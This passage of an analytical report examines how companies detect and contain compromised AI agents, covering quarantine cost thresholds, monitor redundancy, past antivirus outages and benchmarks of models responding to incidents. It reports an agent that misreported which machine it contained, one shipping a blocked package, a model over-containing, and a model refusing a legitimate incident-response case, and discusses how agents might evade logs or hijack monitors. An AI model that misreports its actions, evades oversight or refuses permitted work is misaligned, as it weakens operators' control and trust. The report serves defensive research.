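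More precise marking would keep more healthy work out of quarantine. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source software projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Their tool examines the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes. In a test on an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary marks but missed about 4% of the real influences. It takes at most a fifth of a second per call, which might be fast enough for use during an incident. A company would have to decide whether saving more healthy work is worth missing some real influences.

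Influence can also be hard to see. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a confidential note in its own words, one that picks a different tool because of something on a web page, and one that stores a document and uses it in a report three days later. A search for copied text would miss all three. The paper's tool compares meanings, follows stored memories, and tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect input. It scored 0.928 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.522 for a method that looks only at which tools the data passed through. However, it works on complete logs after the event.

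During an incident, marking too much is probably better than marking too little, since operators can lift a quarantine but often can't reverse a payment. The slower tools are more useful afterwards, when operators have to decide which agents to release.

### What AIRLOCK takes for granted

AIRLOCK needs an alert that identifies the right source. When an alert reports only a symptom, the coordinator can trace the record back to look for the cause. In all 36 test runs of this kind, the coordinator ranked the agent with the symptom first and the true source second. Containment that started from the symptom was often enough, but it failed in all nine runs of a workflow in which other branches had also used a corrupted plan.

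The controller that follows the arrows and chooses the switches is an ordinary algorithm, so an AI monitor would only supply the alert. Sometimes even the alert doesn't need AI. Simple rules about permissions and time limits caught 35 of 36 faults designed to break those rules. But such rules would not catch the invoice agent, because it is allowed to issue refunds.

Zhan and colleagues also assume that a faulty agent doesn't adapt to evade the system. This covers corrupted data, many prompt injections and agents that exceed their limits by mistake, but it excludes agents that try to avoid the record. That is a serious gap when an agent acts against its instructions of its own accord. The record is complete only if every message and action passes through the supervising programs. If the freight company had a shared store outside the system, like the one OpenAI's agents used for messages in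 July, agents could pass on bad output without adding an arrow to the record.

Bad output can also come from outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an error may start with another organisation's agents and arrive by a route the receiving organisation cannot see or control. If a supplier's agent sends a false invoice, the freight company can trace what happened to the invoice after it arrived, but not which other firms received it.

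The coordinator, the supervising programs and the machines they run on have to be trustworthy. AIRLOCK can handle a crash or a lost connection, but an attacker who controlled the coordinator could lift any hold. The coordinator also has to keep up with the logs. In a stress test with 63 agents, some logs arrived almost two minutes late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. The coordinator never wrongly declared an incident contained, but it could not stop actions whose logs had not yet reached it. The present version works for about ten agents on three machines, but roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in July.

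### Agents that remember the bad output

AIRLOCK stops tainted actions but doesn't clean the memory of the agents it stops. After the late alert in the smart home, no response produced a single correct answer, because the corrupted schedule was already in the assistant's memory.

Intervening later leaves more work to repair. Xie and colleagues had one round of contaminated work to undo when they intervened at the second step of a workflow, and almost four when they intervened at the sixth.

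*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The repair began with a list of the faulty memories, so the test did not cover finding them. Deleting only those memories can leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from them. Wiping the whole memory destroyed every healthy memory too and produced a correct answer in only 41% of cases. The paper's method traces what depended on the faulty memories, keeps anything that has independent support, and reruns only the steps that affect the answer. It succeeded in 85.3% of cases and kept every healthy memory.

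However, in 26.6% of the successful cases, the agent went wrong again when it answered the same request from the repaired memory. Rerunning nearly every step reduced this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. Operators usually have time for the slower repair before they release a quarantined agent.

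## How much healthy work is locked out, and when is stopping first worth it?

Most agents that a containing system stops will probably be healthy, even if its monitor is very accurate, because compromised agents are rare.

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are compromised. Its monitor catches 95% of compromised sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy ones. The company will therefore stop 9 or 10 compromised sessions and about 1,000 healthy ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are correct.

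Better detection hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 10 compromised sessions would still stop the same 1,000 healthy ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more. It would leave about 100 wrongful stops, and roughly one alert in 12 would be correct.

### When a 1% chance is enough

It can still make sense to stop an agent on an alert that is probably false. Let C be the cost of a wrongful stop, including late work and the staff time needed to put the agent back. Let L be the loss that a rightful stop prevents, and p the chance that the agent is compromised. On average, stopping the agent saves pL and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

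pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that stopping the freight company's invoice agent for half an hour costs $50 if the agent is healthy and saves $10,000 if it is compromised. L is 200 times C, so stopping is worth it when the chance of compromise is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The alerts are right about 0.94% of the time, so the company should act on every one of them. Over the million sessions, stopping healthy agents costs about $50,000 and stopping compromised ones saves about $95,000.

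The margin is fairly thin, though. If L were only 100 times C, the threshold would be about 1%, and the same alerts would no longer justify a stop. A company that has only guessed at its costs can't be sure whether stopping is worth it.

L also covers only the loss that the stop prevents, which can be far less than the incident's total damage. Even a stop within 35 seconds would have prevented almost none of PocketOS's loss, however valuable its database was. A theft of customer records that takes all night may do less total damage, but a stop in the first minute prevents most of it. Faster enforcement therefore raises L and makes it worth acting on weaker alerts.

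### Holding an agent briefly on suspicion

One way to lower C is to make each stop very short, as in the worm defence that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2003. They took the idea from the SARS outbreak, when health authorities quarantined anyone with vaguely similar symptoms and released people who developed no others. The defence blocks only a machine's suspicious channel and lifts the block automatically after a fixed time, T. Because a false alarm does so little harm, defenders can make the detector more sensitive and catch infected machines earlier.

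The share of healthy machines on hold follows from a simple cycle. Let λ (lambda) be the rate of false alarms for a healthy machine that is not on hold. On average, the machine runs for a time of 1/λ before a false alarm and then spends a time of T on hold. The share of its time on hold is therefore

T / (1/λ + T) = λT / (1 + λT)

If each machine has one false alarm a day, a 60-second hold locks out 0.07% of healthy machines at any moment. With the same detector, an eight-hour hold, about as long as an overnight wait for staff, locks out 25%. The share depends only on the false-alarm rate λ multiplied by the hold time T, so a detector with ten times as many false alarms locks out the same share if each hold is a tenth as long, but it interrupts machines ten times as often.

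The same formula also applies to infected machines, which set off the detector much more often. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer among 75,000 vulnerable machines, with 10-second holds. Their detector took an average of 5 seconds to catch an infected machine and raised two false alarms a day for each healthy one. Infected machines therefore spent about two-thirds of their time on hold. Before the worm spread, only about 17 healthy machines would have been on hold at any moment.

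The holds cut the worm's rate of spread to about a third. According to the paper's equations, the worm took a little over six minutes to infect half of the machines, compared with about two minutes without the holds.

The worm still reached every machine eventually, because nobody was repairing them. In further simulations, it spread even when staff cleaned 1% of infected machines every second. To prevent an outbreak, they would have had to clean about 3.2% a second with the holds, or 7% without them. No human team could keep up either pace, so brief holds mainly gain time for a measure that works on all machines at once, such as a filter.

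Zou and colleagues wanted a later version to automatically lengthen holds and make the detector more sensitive when a worm is spreading fast. A company could do the same with its agents. Once it has confirmed that one agent is compromised, the next alert about an agent on the same model is more likely to be right, so p is higher and a longer hold is easier to justify.

### Is automatic release safe for an agent?

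Automatic release is riskier with an agent than with a worm, because an agent may need only one action to do its worst damage. In the simulation, infected machines ran unrestricted for an average of five seconds between holds, more than half the time the PocketOS deletion took.

A hold also leaves any hidden instructions in the agent's memory. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for catastrophic incidents, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". OpenAI's restart of its evaluations in July 2026 had much the same result on a smaller scale.

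Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The invoice agent, for example, could resume reading invoices and drafting refunds after a minute, but could not send money or export records until a person had looked at the alert. A false alarm would then delay a few actions without idling the agent all night.

The company could also use the minute for a second, slower check. Suppose a second monitor catches 95% of the compromised sessions passed to it and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, only about 10 of the 1,000 healthy sessions on hold would stay there, along with 9 compromised ones. But two AI systems reading the same log will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

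Releasing an unchecked agent with all its old permissions seems reasonable only if it can do nothing that the company couldn't easily reverse.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

The calculations so far treat false alarms as separate events that each affect one agent. But one mistake in a detection rule can lock out thousands of machines at once. This does much more harm per machine, because no spare machines are left to take over the work and there are too few staff to make repairs. Two security companies have made mistakes on this scale.

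At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to the list of patterns its software used to recognise viruses. According to Krebs on Security (2010), the update made the software misidentify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software tried to destroy or quarantine the file. The computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

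McAfee's testing should have caught a mistake that disabled such a common version of Windows. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) gives an IT administrator's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer. One of the engineer's colleagues had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems, and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not reveal the problem. McAfee also could not withdraw the file quickly, because the file was already on many servers.

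McAfee put the damage at less than half of one per cent of its business customers. It wouldn't say how many machines were affected, but IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. The harm was very uneven. Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, reports that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's hospitals and medical school went down. Staff there blocked the update remotely before it reached the rest, and enough machines kept working for patient care to continue. In Rhode Island, a third of hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*.

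McAfee had a corrected update and a repair tool out by the next day, but a computer that keeps restarting can't easily download either. Technicians had to visit the machines, and one estimate in IEEE Spectrum was that each took 30 minutes to fix. InformationWeek describes a multinational with 50,000 machines in this state, which would take about 25,000 hours of labour at that rate. Jason says organisations suffered for a few hours to a few days.

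### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's failure was larger, and it came from a faulty update rather than a false alarm. The company's Falcon software watches for attacks on customers' computers using detection rules that CrowdStrike sends over the internet. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released two new rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew the faulty one at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

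CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a miscount. Rules of this type could test 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. One of the July 19 rules required a particular value, which made the software try to read an item that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 items.

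Withdrawing the rule did not revive machines that had already crashed. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* checked from outside whether American hospitals' online services responded, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the services whose recovery it measured, 58.1% were back within 6 hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours.

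CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules went to every customer at once, presumably because a rule against a new attack is most useful on the first day. CrowdStrike has since started releasing rules in stages too. If it had sent the faulty rule to 1% of the 8.5 million machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

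A containing system for AI agents needs similar limits. A company could let it stop at most 20 agents in ten minutes without a person's approval, which would contain a mistake like McAfee's. But that limit would also have delayed the response to OpenAI's July incident, which involved hundreds of agents. It is probably better to let each new detection rule stop only a handful of agents in its first few hours, and to set no limit on proven rules.

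This leaves a gap in protection while a new rule is being tested. McAfee's own advice to customers included delaying updates so that someone else would find the faults first, and Jason asks what happens if everyone delays.

Recovery was slow because McAfee and CrowdStrike had disabled the machines their customers needed to receive the repair. This also suggests stopping an agent by refusing it model output or suspending its credentials, since a company can then reverse a mistaken stop without needing anything from the agent or its machine.

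### Lockouts that an attacker provokes

An attacker may be able to disrupt a company without compromising any agents if the company's own containing system will stop healthy ones. For example, the attacker might send the freight company invoices with obvious attack text on the busiest night of the year. Even if the invoice agent ignores the text, an oversensitive monitor may raise an alert that gets the agent stopped.

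The attacker then controls the false-alarm rate, λ. If the attacker raises it from one to 20 a day for each agent, eight-hour holds lock out 87% of healthy agents instead of 25%. With 60-second holds, the share rises only from 0.07% to 1.4%. Short holds are therefore a fairly good defence against this kind of disruption, as long as the release doesn't put a compromised agent back to work.

It would also help if the monitor weighed an agent's actions more heavily than its inputs. Hidden instructions in an invoice are a good reason to examine the invoice and watch the agent more closely. They become a reason to stop the agent when it starts exporting customer records. However, waiting for the agent to act can use up the seconds in which stopping it would help most.

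Repeated false alarms also tempt staff to make the monitor less sensitive or stop reading its alerts. An attacker could trigger false alarms deliberately to cause this, then carry out the real attack later.

### Restricting an agent before stopping it

There are usually options between stopping an agent and leaving it alone. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with four levels of containment, developed largely at the bank Barclays. Its examples show why an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. A trading agent stopped halfway through a series of trades may leave the bank exposed to a price change that the remaining trades would have covered. Blocking an agent that checks other agents' risks could disrupt supervision of a whole trading desk.

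At MI9's first level, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person must approve its high-risk decisions. At the second, it can finish its current task but can't plan new ones. The third level takes away some of its tools or makes them read-only. At the fourth, the agent runs in a closed environment where its tools return realistic answers but have no effect outside. MI9 ends the process only if these measures fail. For the same violation, it restricts an agent sooner if the agent is more autonomous, adapts more to feedback and remembers more between sessions.

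Partial restriction can be the better choice even when the alert is strong enough to justify a full stop. Suppose the freight company could hold the invoice agent's refunds and exports for half an hour while the agent went on matching invoices. This would cost only $2 if the agent is healthy and prevent $8,000 of the $10,000 loss if it is compromised. With alerts that are right 0.94% of the time, the averages are:

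| Response to an alert | Cost if the agent is healthy | Loss prevented if it is compromised | Average gain per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hold refunds and exports | $2 | $8,000 | $73 |
| Stop the agent | $50 | $10,000 | $45 |

Moving from the hold to a full stop costs another $48 and prevents another $2,000 of loss. By the same rule as before, that is worthwhile only if the chance of compromise is above 48/2,048, or about 2.3%. The company should start with the hold and stop the agent if further evidence raises the chance above that threshold. AIRLOCK uses a minimum cut to make a similar choice across many connected agents at once.

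In a test of 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, and 0.0121% of its detections were false positives. But a language model wrote these scenarios around violations, and the share of detections that are false depends heavily on how common violations are. The 0.0121% figure is therefore little help in estimating how many healthy agents MI9 would restrict in a million mostly healthy sessions. MI9 also blocked only 57.8% of the attempted violations while they were happening, so it detected many that it did not stop.

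Wang and colleagues design the part of MI9 that checks sequences of actions to miss some violations rather than interrupt legitimate work, because they think a wrongful halt is often the worse mistake. If C is larger than L, the threshold is above 50%, and the company should stop an agent only when it is more likely compromised than not. C may well be larger than L when a routine transfer is missing an approval, but that is hard to believe when an agent is copying the whole customer list, so a company probably needs different thresholds for different kinds of violation.

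### Matching the response to the severity

Gruetzemacher applies a similar idea to incidents that threaten whole countries and sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 responses stay within a single data centre and include automatic kill switches and isolating particular systems. Class 1 responses include shutting down cloud regions or parts of a national network. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people.

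The framework also recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, it recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic stops that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For a system that works to undermine human control, it recommends escalating measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

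Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because of the harm a false alarm would do. The decision rule leads to the same conclusion. If shutting down a power grid would do a quarter as much harm as the incident it prevents, the shutdown is worth it only when the alert has more than a 20% chance of being right. That is about 20 times the chance in the opening example, so an organisation needs far better evidence than a single monitor can provide.

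For ordinary companies, the harder part is telling accidents from deliberate resistance. The framework doesn't cover detection or verification, so it offers little help with this. A cautious company could automatically stop the agent first in both cases, then use the cause to decide how easily it may return.

### Acting first or asking first

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, give their customers nearly opposite advice about human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends isolating an agent automatically within minutes once its behaviour departs far enough from normal. It lists manual quarantine as a mistake because a compromised agent could keep operating for hours before a human responds.

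The automatic sequence first saves a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a rule to the agent's account that denies all permissions. Finally, it notifies the systems that depend on the agent so that they can switch to a safe fallback. AWS also recommends that more than one person authorise the agent's return.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a monitor that flags leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, and prompt injection. According to the documentation, the product never quarantines an agent automatically. A person first reviews the agent's history, then either clears the flags or clicks a button to cut the agent off from its model. A reviewer who makes a mistake can undo it in seconds.

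Which approach is better depends largely on how soon somebody will look at the alert. Suppose that $20 of the $50 cost of wrongly stopping the invoice agent comes from the interruption itself and the other $30 from half an hour of idleness, at $1 a minute. Suppose also that a compromised agent would do its $10,000 of damage evenly over the same half-hour, at about $333 a minute. If a person takes m minutes to review the alert, stopping the agent during the review is worthwhile when

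0.0094 × 333m > 0.99 × (20 + m)

Stopping the agent first is worth it if m is more than about nine minutes. A company can reasonably ask first if an engineer is at the screen, but should stop the agent first if its staff are asleep. If the interruption itself cost nothing, m would cancel out, and stopping the agent during the review would always be better at these prices.

Real damage doesn't accumulate so evenly. If it all happens within seconds, neither approach helps much, and the company would have to require approval before the action.

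Asking first also works only if there are few enough alerts for people to review. The opening example produces about 1,010 alerts, which would take 84 hours to review at five minutes each. By default, MuleSoft waits an hour before repeating the same kind of alert about the same agent, which reduces the load somewhat. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a compromise between asking first and acting first.

The advice from AWS can delay the return of healthy agents after a false alarm. If two people have to approve an agent's return and both are asleep, a false alarm at 2.41 a.m. can become an eight-hour hold. Holds that long would lock out a quarter of the healthy agents if each had one false alarm a day, but only about 0.3% if each had one every 100 days, which most companies could tolerate. Automatic isolation with slow release therefore needs a much more accurate monitor than brief holds do.

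AWS tries to get that accuracy by measuring what is normal for each agent. It might track how many emails a customer-support agent sends and which commands a coding agent runs. The fallbacks also lower C. If the freight company has a simple program that can book lorries while its usual agent is in quarantine, it loses much less from a wrongful stop.

### Quarantining other people's machines

When the freight company contains its own agent, it suffers the harm from both kinds of mistake. The incentives are different when someone else controls the stop, such as a model provider that can suspend a customer's agent. A wrongful stop mostly hurts the customer, while the provider may be blamed for an attack it failed to prevent. A provider that considers only the harm to itself will therefore tend to stop too many agents.

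In 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed something similar for home computers. Internet providers would disconnect infected machines, clean them and let them back on. The security expert Bruce Schneier took the idea seriously in *Internet Quarantines*, on his blog Schneier on Security, but listed four conditions for a quarantine to work. The infection has to be easy to recognise, the separation has to be effective, the share of the population needing quarantine has to be small, and the benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks.

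AI agents do poorly on the first condition, because a compromised agent can look like a healthy one doing an unusual job. They may also fail the third. If thousands of agents run on the same model and share its flaw, quarantining every affected agent could shut down most of the provider's service.

Schneier was more worried about who would decide. A company or university owns its network and can set the rules, but nobody has that authority over the whole internet. People who lost their connection would need a way to appeal, and Schneier did not think a for-profit company should run it. The quarantine, which Schneier called "an enforcement mechanism just begging to be used", could also come to serve other purposes, such as disconnecting people with unlicensed software or pirated films.

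Some users could not safely lose their connection because they relied on it for their only phone or a medical device. It could also be unsafe to cut off an AI agent that answers a clinic's calls, and the provider may not know that it does. Customers could tell the provider in advance which agents people depend on and whom to call about them. For those agents, the provider could withdraw the riskiest permissions first and give the clinic time to have a person answer its calls.

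## What if the containing system errs, fails or is compromised?

Once the freight company lets an AI system stop its invoice agent, that system can also go wrong. At 2.41 a.m. it might mistake the exports for the monthly backup and raise no alert. It might raise the alert but isolate the wrong agent, the one that books lorries. Its server might have crashed an hour earlier. Or an attacker might have taken it over, much as the Witty worm infected machines through their security software, and might be using it to protect the invoice agent or to halt all the others.

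Each failure needs a different remedy. A second monitor may catch a compromise that the first one missed. Stopping the wrong agent is in one respect worse than stopping none, because staff think the incident is over while a healthy agent's work is halted. An outage is easy to notice, so the company can decide beforehand what its agents should do during one. A takeover may be the hardest to notice, since a hijacked monitor that raises no alerts looks just like a working monitor with nothing to report.

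### Failing open and failing closed

When the containing system breaks down, the agents can either carry on (failing open) or stop until it returns (failing closed). Failing open leaves a compromised agent free to act for the whole outage. Failing closed stops the healthy agents too, so none of them can be more available than the containing system. If that system works 99.9% of the time, its outages will stop every agent that relies on it for almost nine hours a year.

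The rule for acting on a doubtful alert also applies when the containing system fails. At the prices given earlier for the invoice agent, failing closed (stopping the agent) for half an hour is worthwhile if the chance of a compromise during the outage is above about 0.5%. If crashes happen at random and only 10 sessions in a million are compromised, the chance is below that threshold, so the company should let the agent carry on.

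Crashes aren't always random. OpenAI's own agents brought down Artifactory in July 2026, and an attacker who knows that agents keep running during an outage has a good reason to cause one. Failing closed, which means stopping the agents during an outage, is worthwhile if agents or attackers cause more than about one outage in 200. It is harder to justify for an eight-hour outage, when the idle time would cost about $500 and the threshold would rise to almost 5%.

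Failing closed also gives attackers a reason to crash the containing system, since that would halt the company's whole night shift. Holding only the agent's refunds and exports during an outage avoids much of this disruption. At the earlier prices, the narrower hold is worthwhile if even one outage in 4,000 hides a compromise.

Stopping also has to be safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each ran a pair of separately written programs and compared the results. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and the aircraft could still fly and land using backup procedures. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it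 needs a fallback. An agent that answers a clinic's calls likewise needs a fallback. OpenAI's research jobs can more easily wait, so a fail-closed Control Room is a reasonable choice for them.

### How well do AI systems respond to incidents?

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on the work that follows a break-in. The researchers, mostly at Alibaba, attacked ten of their own cloud servers over a real network and saved a copy of each disk. They gave each model these copies, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had set off an alert, so the models had to search the disks for traces of the rest, then write reports on what had happened and plans for repairing the damage.

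Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a model could earn up to three points for finding the problem, backing it with evidence and tracing its cause, and up to two for a correct and complete repair. Three AI models from different companies graded the reports. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, their scores correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's.

All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best overall, scored 79.0% for finding and 65.7% for repair. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model fully solved any of the ten cases.

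The plans usually began correctly, by ending a malicious process or deleting its file, but stopped too soon. Many left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the business's own service still worked. The models averaged 58.8% on finding the hidden settings that let an attacker back in after a restart, compared with 75.4% on malicious files, processes and connections.

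A written procedure based on the routines of a working response team raised GPT-5.4's repair score on one case from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's score for finding problems fell by 12 points on another case, probably because the model stopped looking when it reached the end of the procedure.

The test had no deadline and required only a plan, so it provides little evidence of how well these models would stop an agent in the first minute. It is more relevant to deciding when to release an agent from containment. An AI system that reports an incident as repaired may well have left the attacker a way back in, which is a good reason for a person to check before the agent returns to work. Newer models probably do better, since most model families improved from one version to the next.

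Claude Opus 4.7 also refused every attempt at one of the ten cases on safety grounds, so its average covers the other nine. In a containing system, a refusal like that is an outage, and checking that the server is running would not detect it. The software that enforces stops should treat any reply other than a clear verdict as a failure.

### Too many stops and too few

Models can also act too readily. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on responding to 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 contained something in every incident, and in 82.5% of them it contained at least one thing it should have left alone. It correctly identified the real threat, so it lacked restraint rather than skill at detection. It looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. Simple software could require this step by rejecting any order to isolate an agent whose records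 the containing system has not opened.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows the opposite mistake in a simulated response to 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. In the automatic version, an AI model isolated the target if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if it judged the activity harmless, and passed the rest to a person. This cut the median to 8.9 minutes and human reviews from 76 a day to 6, but the defenders contained only 17 attacks.

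Some attacks got through because the model had closed the alerts about them, and nobody looked at those alerts again. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so part of the gain in speed may come from the automatic system acting only on the obvious ones. The system took 16 actions a day, of which 2 hit harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% barely helped, since 1.3 of 14 actions a day were still wrongful.

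These results suggest letting an AI system stop agents, but not letting it dismiss alerts without review. People can't review every dismissal, but they could check a random sample each day, and a different model could read the rest.

### The right machine and the wrong one

A team of agents can contain the wrong target even when one of them has information identifying the right one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with information that the others could not see. In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent had a record that traced the attack to the machine vpn-gw-2. When it asked the lead agent which machine it had contained, the lead named a different one, vpn-gw-1.

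The analyst objected that vpn-gw-1 had only been renewing a certificate and asked the lead to contain vpn-gw-2. The lead replied, "I cannot authorize changing the lead desk's containment target." The analyst then filed a report that named the right machine in its text but listed vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained machine. The run still scored 0.71 out of 1 because the score covered many other parts of the task.

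The researchers had privately instructed the lead to cover up what happened, so the case doesn't show how often an honest lead would contain the wrong machine by mistake. It does illustrate a weakness in how the team divided its work, because the analyst had the evidence but only the lead had the authority to act on it. In another scenario, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

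Better analysis would not have helped in either case. Nor can a company count on agents to check one another, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source, unprompted, to test another's factual claim. The enforcement software could make a simpler check by comparing the machine named in the stop order with the one in the evidence. If they differ, it could page a person, whatever the lead agent has decided. It could also isolate both machines until the person arrives, if that would cause little disruption.

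### Two monitors and one stop

Chemical plants have long dealt with similar problems. The ordinary control system keeps the pressure in a tank within limits, and a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, shuts the plant down if the pressure gets too high. Engineers often use power or compressed air to hold the safety valve in its running position, so that the valve moves to its safe position if the supply fails. They also install several sensors, because a single sensor can miss a real danger or shut the plant down when nothing is wrong.

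A company with two AI monitors has to choose whether either can trigger a shutdown or both must agree, just as engineers do with two sensors. Suppose that each monitor misses 5% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

If either monitor can stop an agent, a compromised agent gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But either monitor can also stop a healthy agent by mistake, so the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to about 0.2%.

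If both must agree, a single miss is enough to let a compromised agent through. The miss rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost double that of one monitor. False alarms almost disappear, because two independent mistakes coincide only 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% of the time. Plants often use three sensors and act when any two agree, which does well on both counts:

| Who can stop an agent | Missed, per 1,000 compromised sessions | Wrongly stopped, per 1,000,000 healthy sessions |
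|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 50 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 2.5 | about 2,000 |
| Two that must agree | 97.5 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 7.25 | 3 |

The choice between the two-monitor rules depends on how much disruption a stop would cause. Letting either monitor act alone makes sense for a brief hold on refunds, which does little harm if it is wrong. Requiring both monitors to agree makes more sense before shutting down a whole service. A company can use both rules with the same two monitors.

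The rules also behave differently when one monitor goes down. If either monitor can stop an agent on its own, the remaining one still can. If both must agree, the remaining one can't stop any agent unless the company counts a missing vote as a vote to stop. A rule that requires agreement therefore fails open by default, which its designers might easily overlook.

If either of two monitors can halt an agent alone, an attacker who takes over one can halt healthy agents but can't prevent the other from halting a compromised one. If both must agree, the attacker can keep a compromised agent running but can't halt a healthy one without the other's vote. With three monitors and a rule that any two can act, an attacker who controls one can't halt a healthy agent or protect a compromised one, as long as the other two monitors make no mistakes.

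### When both monitors fail for the same reason

All these figures hold only if one monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Two monitors that use the same model, read the same incomplete log or run on the same server can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe these as multiple failures with a shared cause, which can undo the benefit of having a backup. The nuclear industry led the work on estimating them, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975.

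A simple estimate splits each monitor's misses into two groups. A share β of them have a common cause, and both monitors miss those cases together. The remaining misses are independent. If each monitor misses a share p of compromised agents, the chance that both miss one is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared misses, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With p at 5% and β at 20%, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.16%. So 1.16% of compromised agents get past both monitors, more than four times the 0.25% for independent monitors. *Beta Factor Model*, published by the engineering software company PTC, gives a basic version that omits the second term.

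A third monitor would hardly help. If any of the three could stop an agent but a common cause could make all three fail, the shared 1% would remain and only the 0.16% would shrink. The formula assumes that a common cause defeats every monitor at once, which is pessimistic if one of the three is quite different from the others. Reducing β from 20% to 5% would help much more, lowering the joint miss rate for two monitors to about 0.48%.

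False alarms can also have common causes, such as an unusual but legitimate job that both monitors mistake for theft. Requiring two monitors to agree then protects much less against lockouts than it would if their false alarms were independent. If 20% of false alarms are shared, the pair would wrongly stop about 200 healthy sessions in a million, compared with 1 if the alarms were independent and about 1,000 with a single monitor.

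### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to avoid shared software failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification without discussing it, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

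Six of the programs never failed, and all 27 were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures often involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

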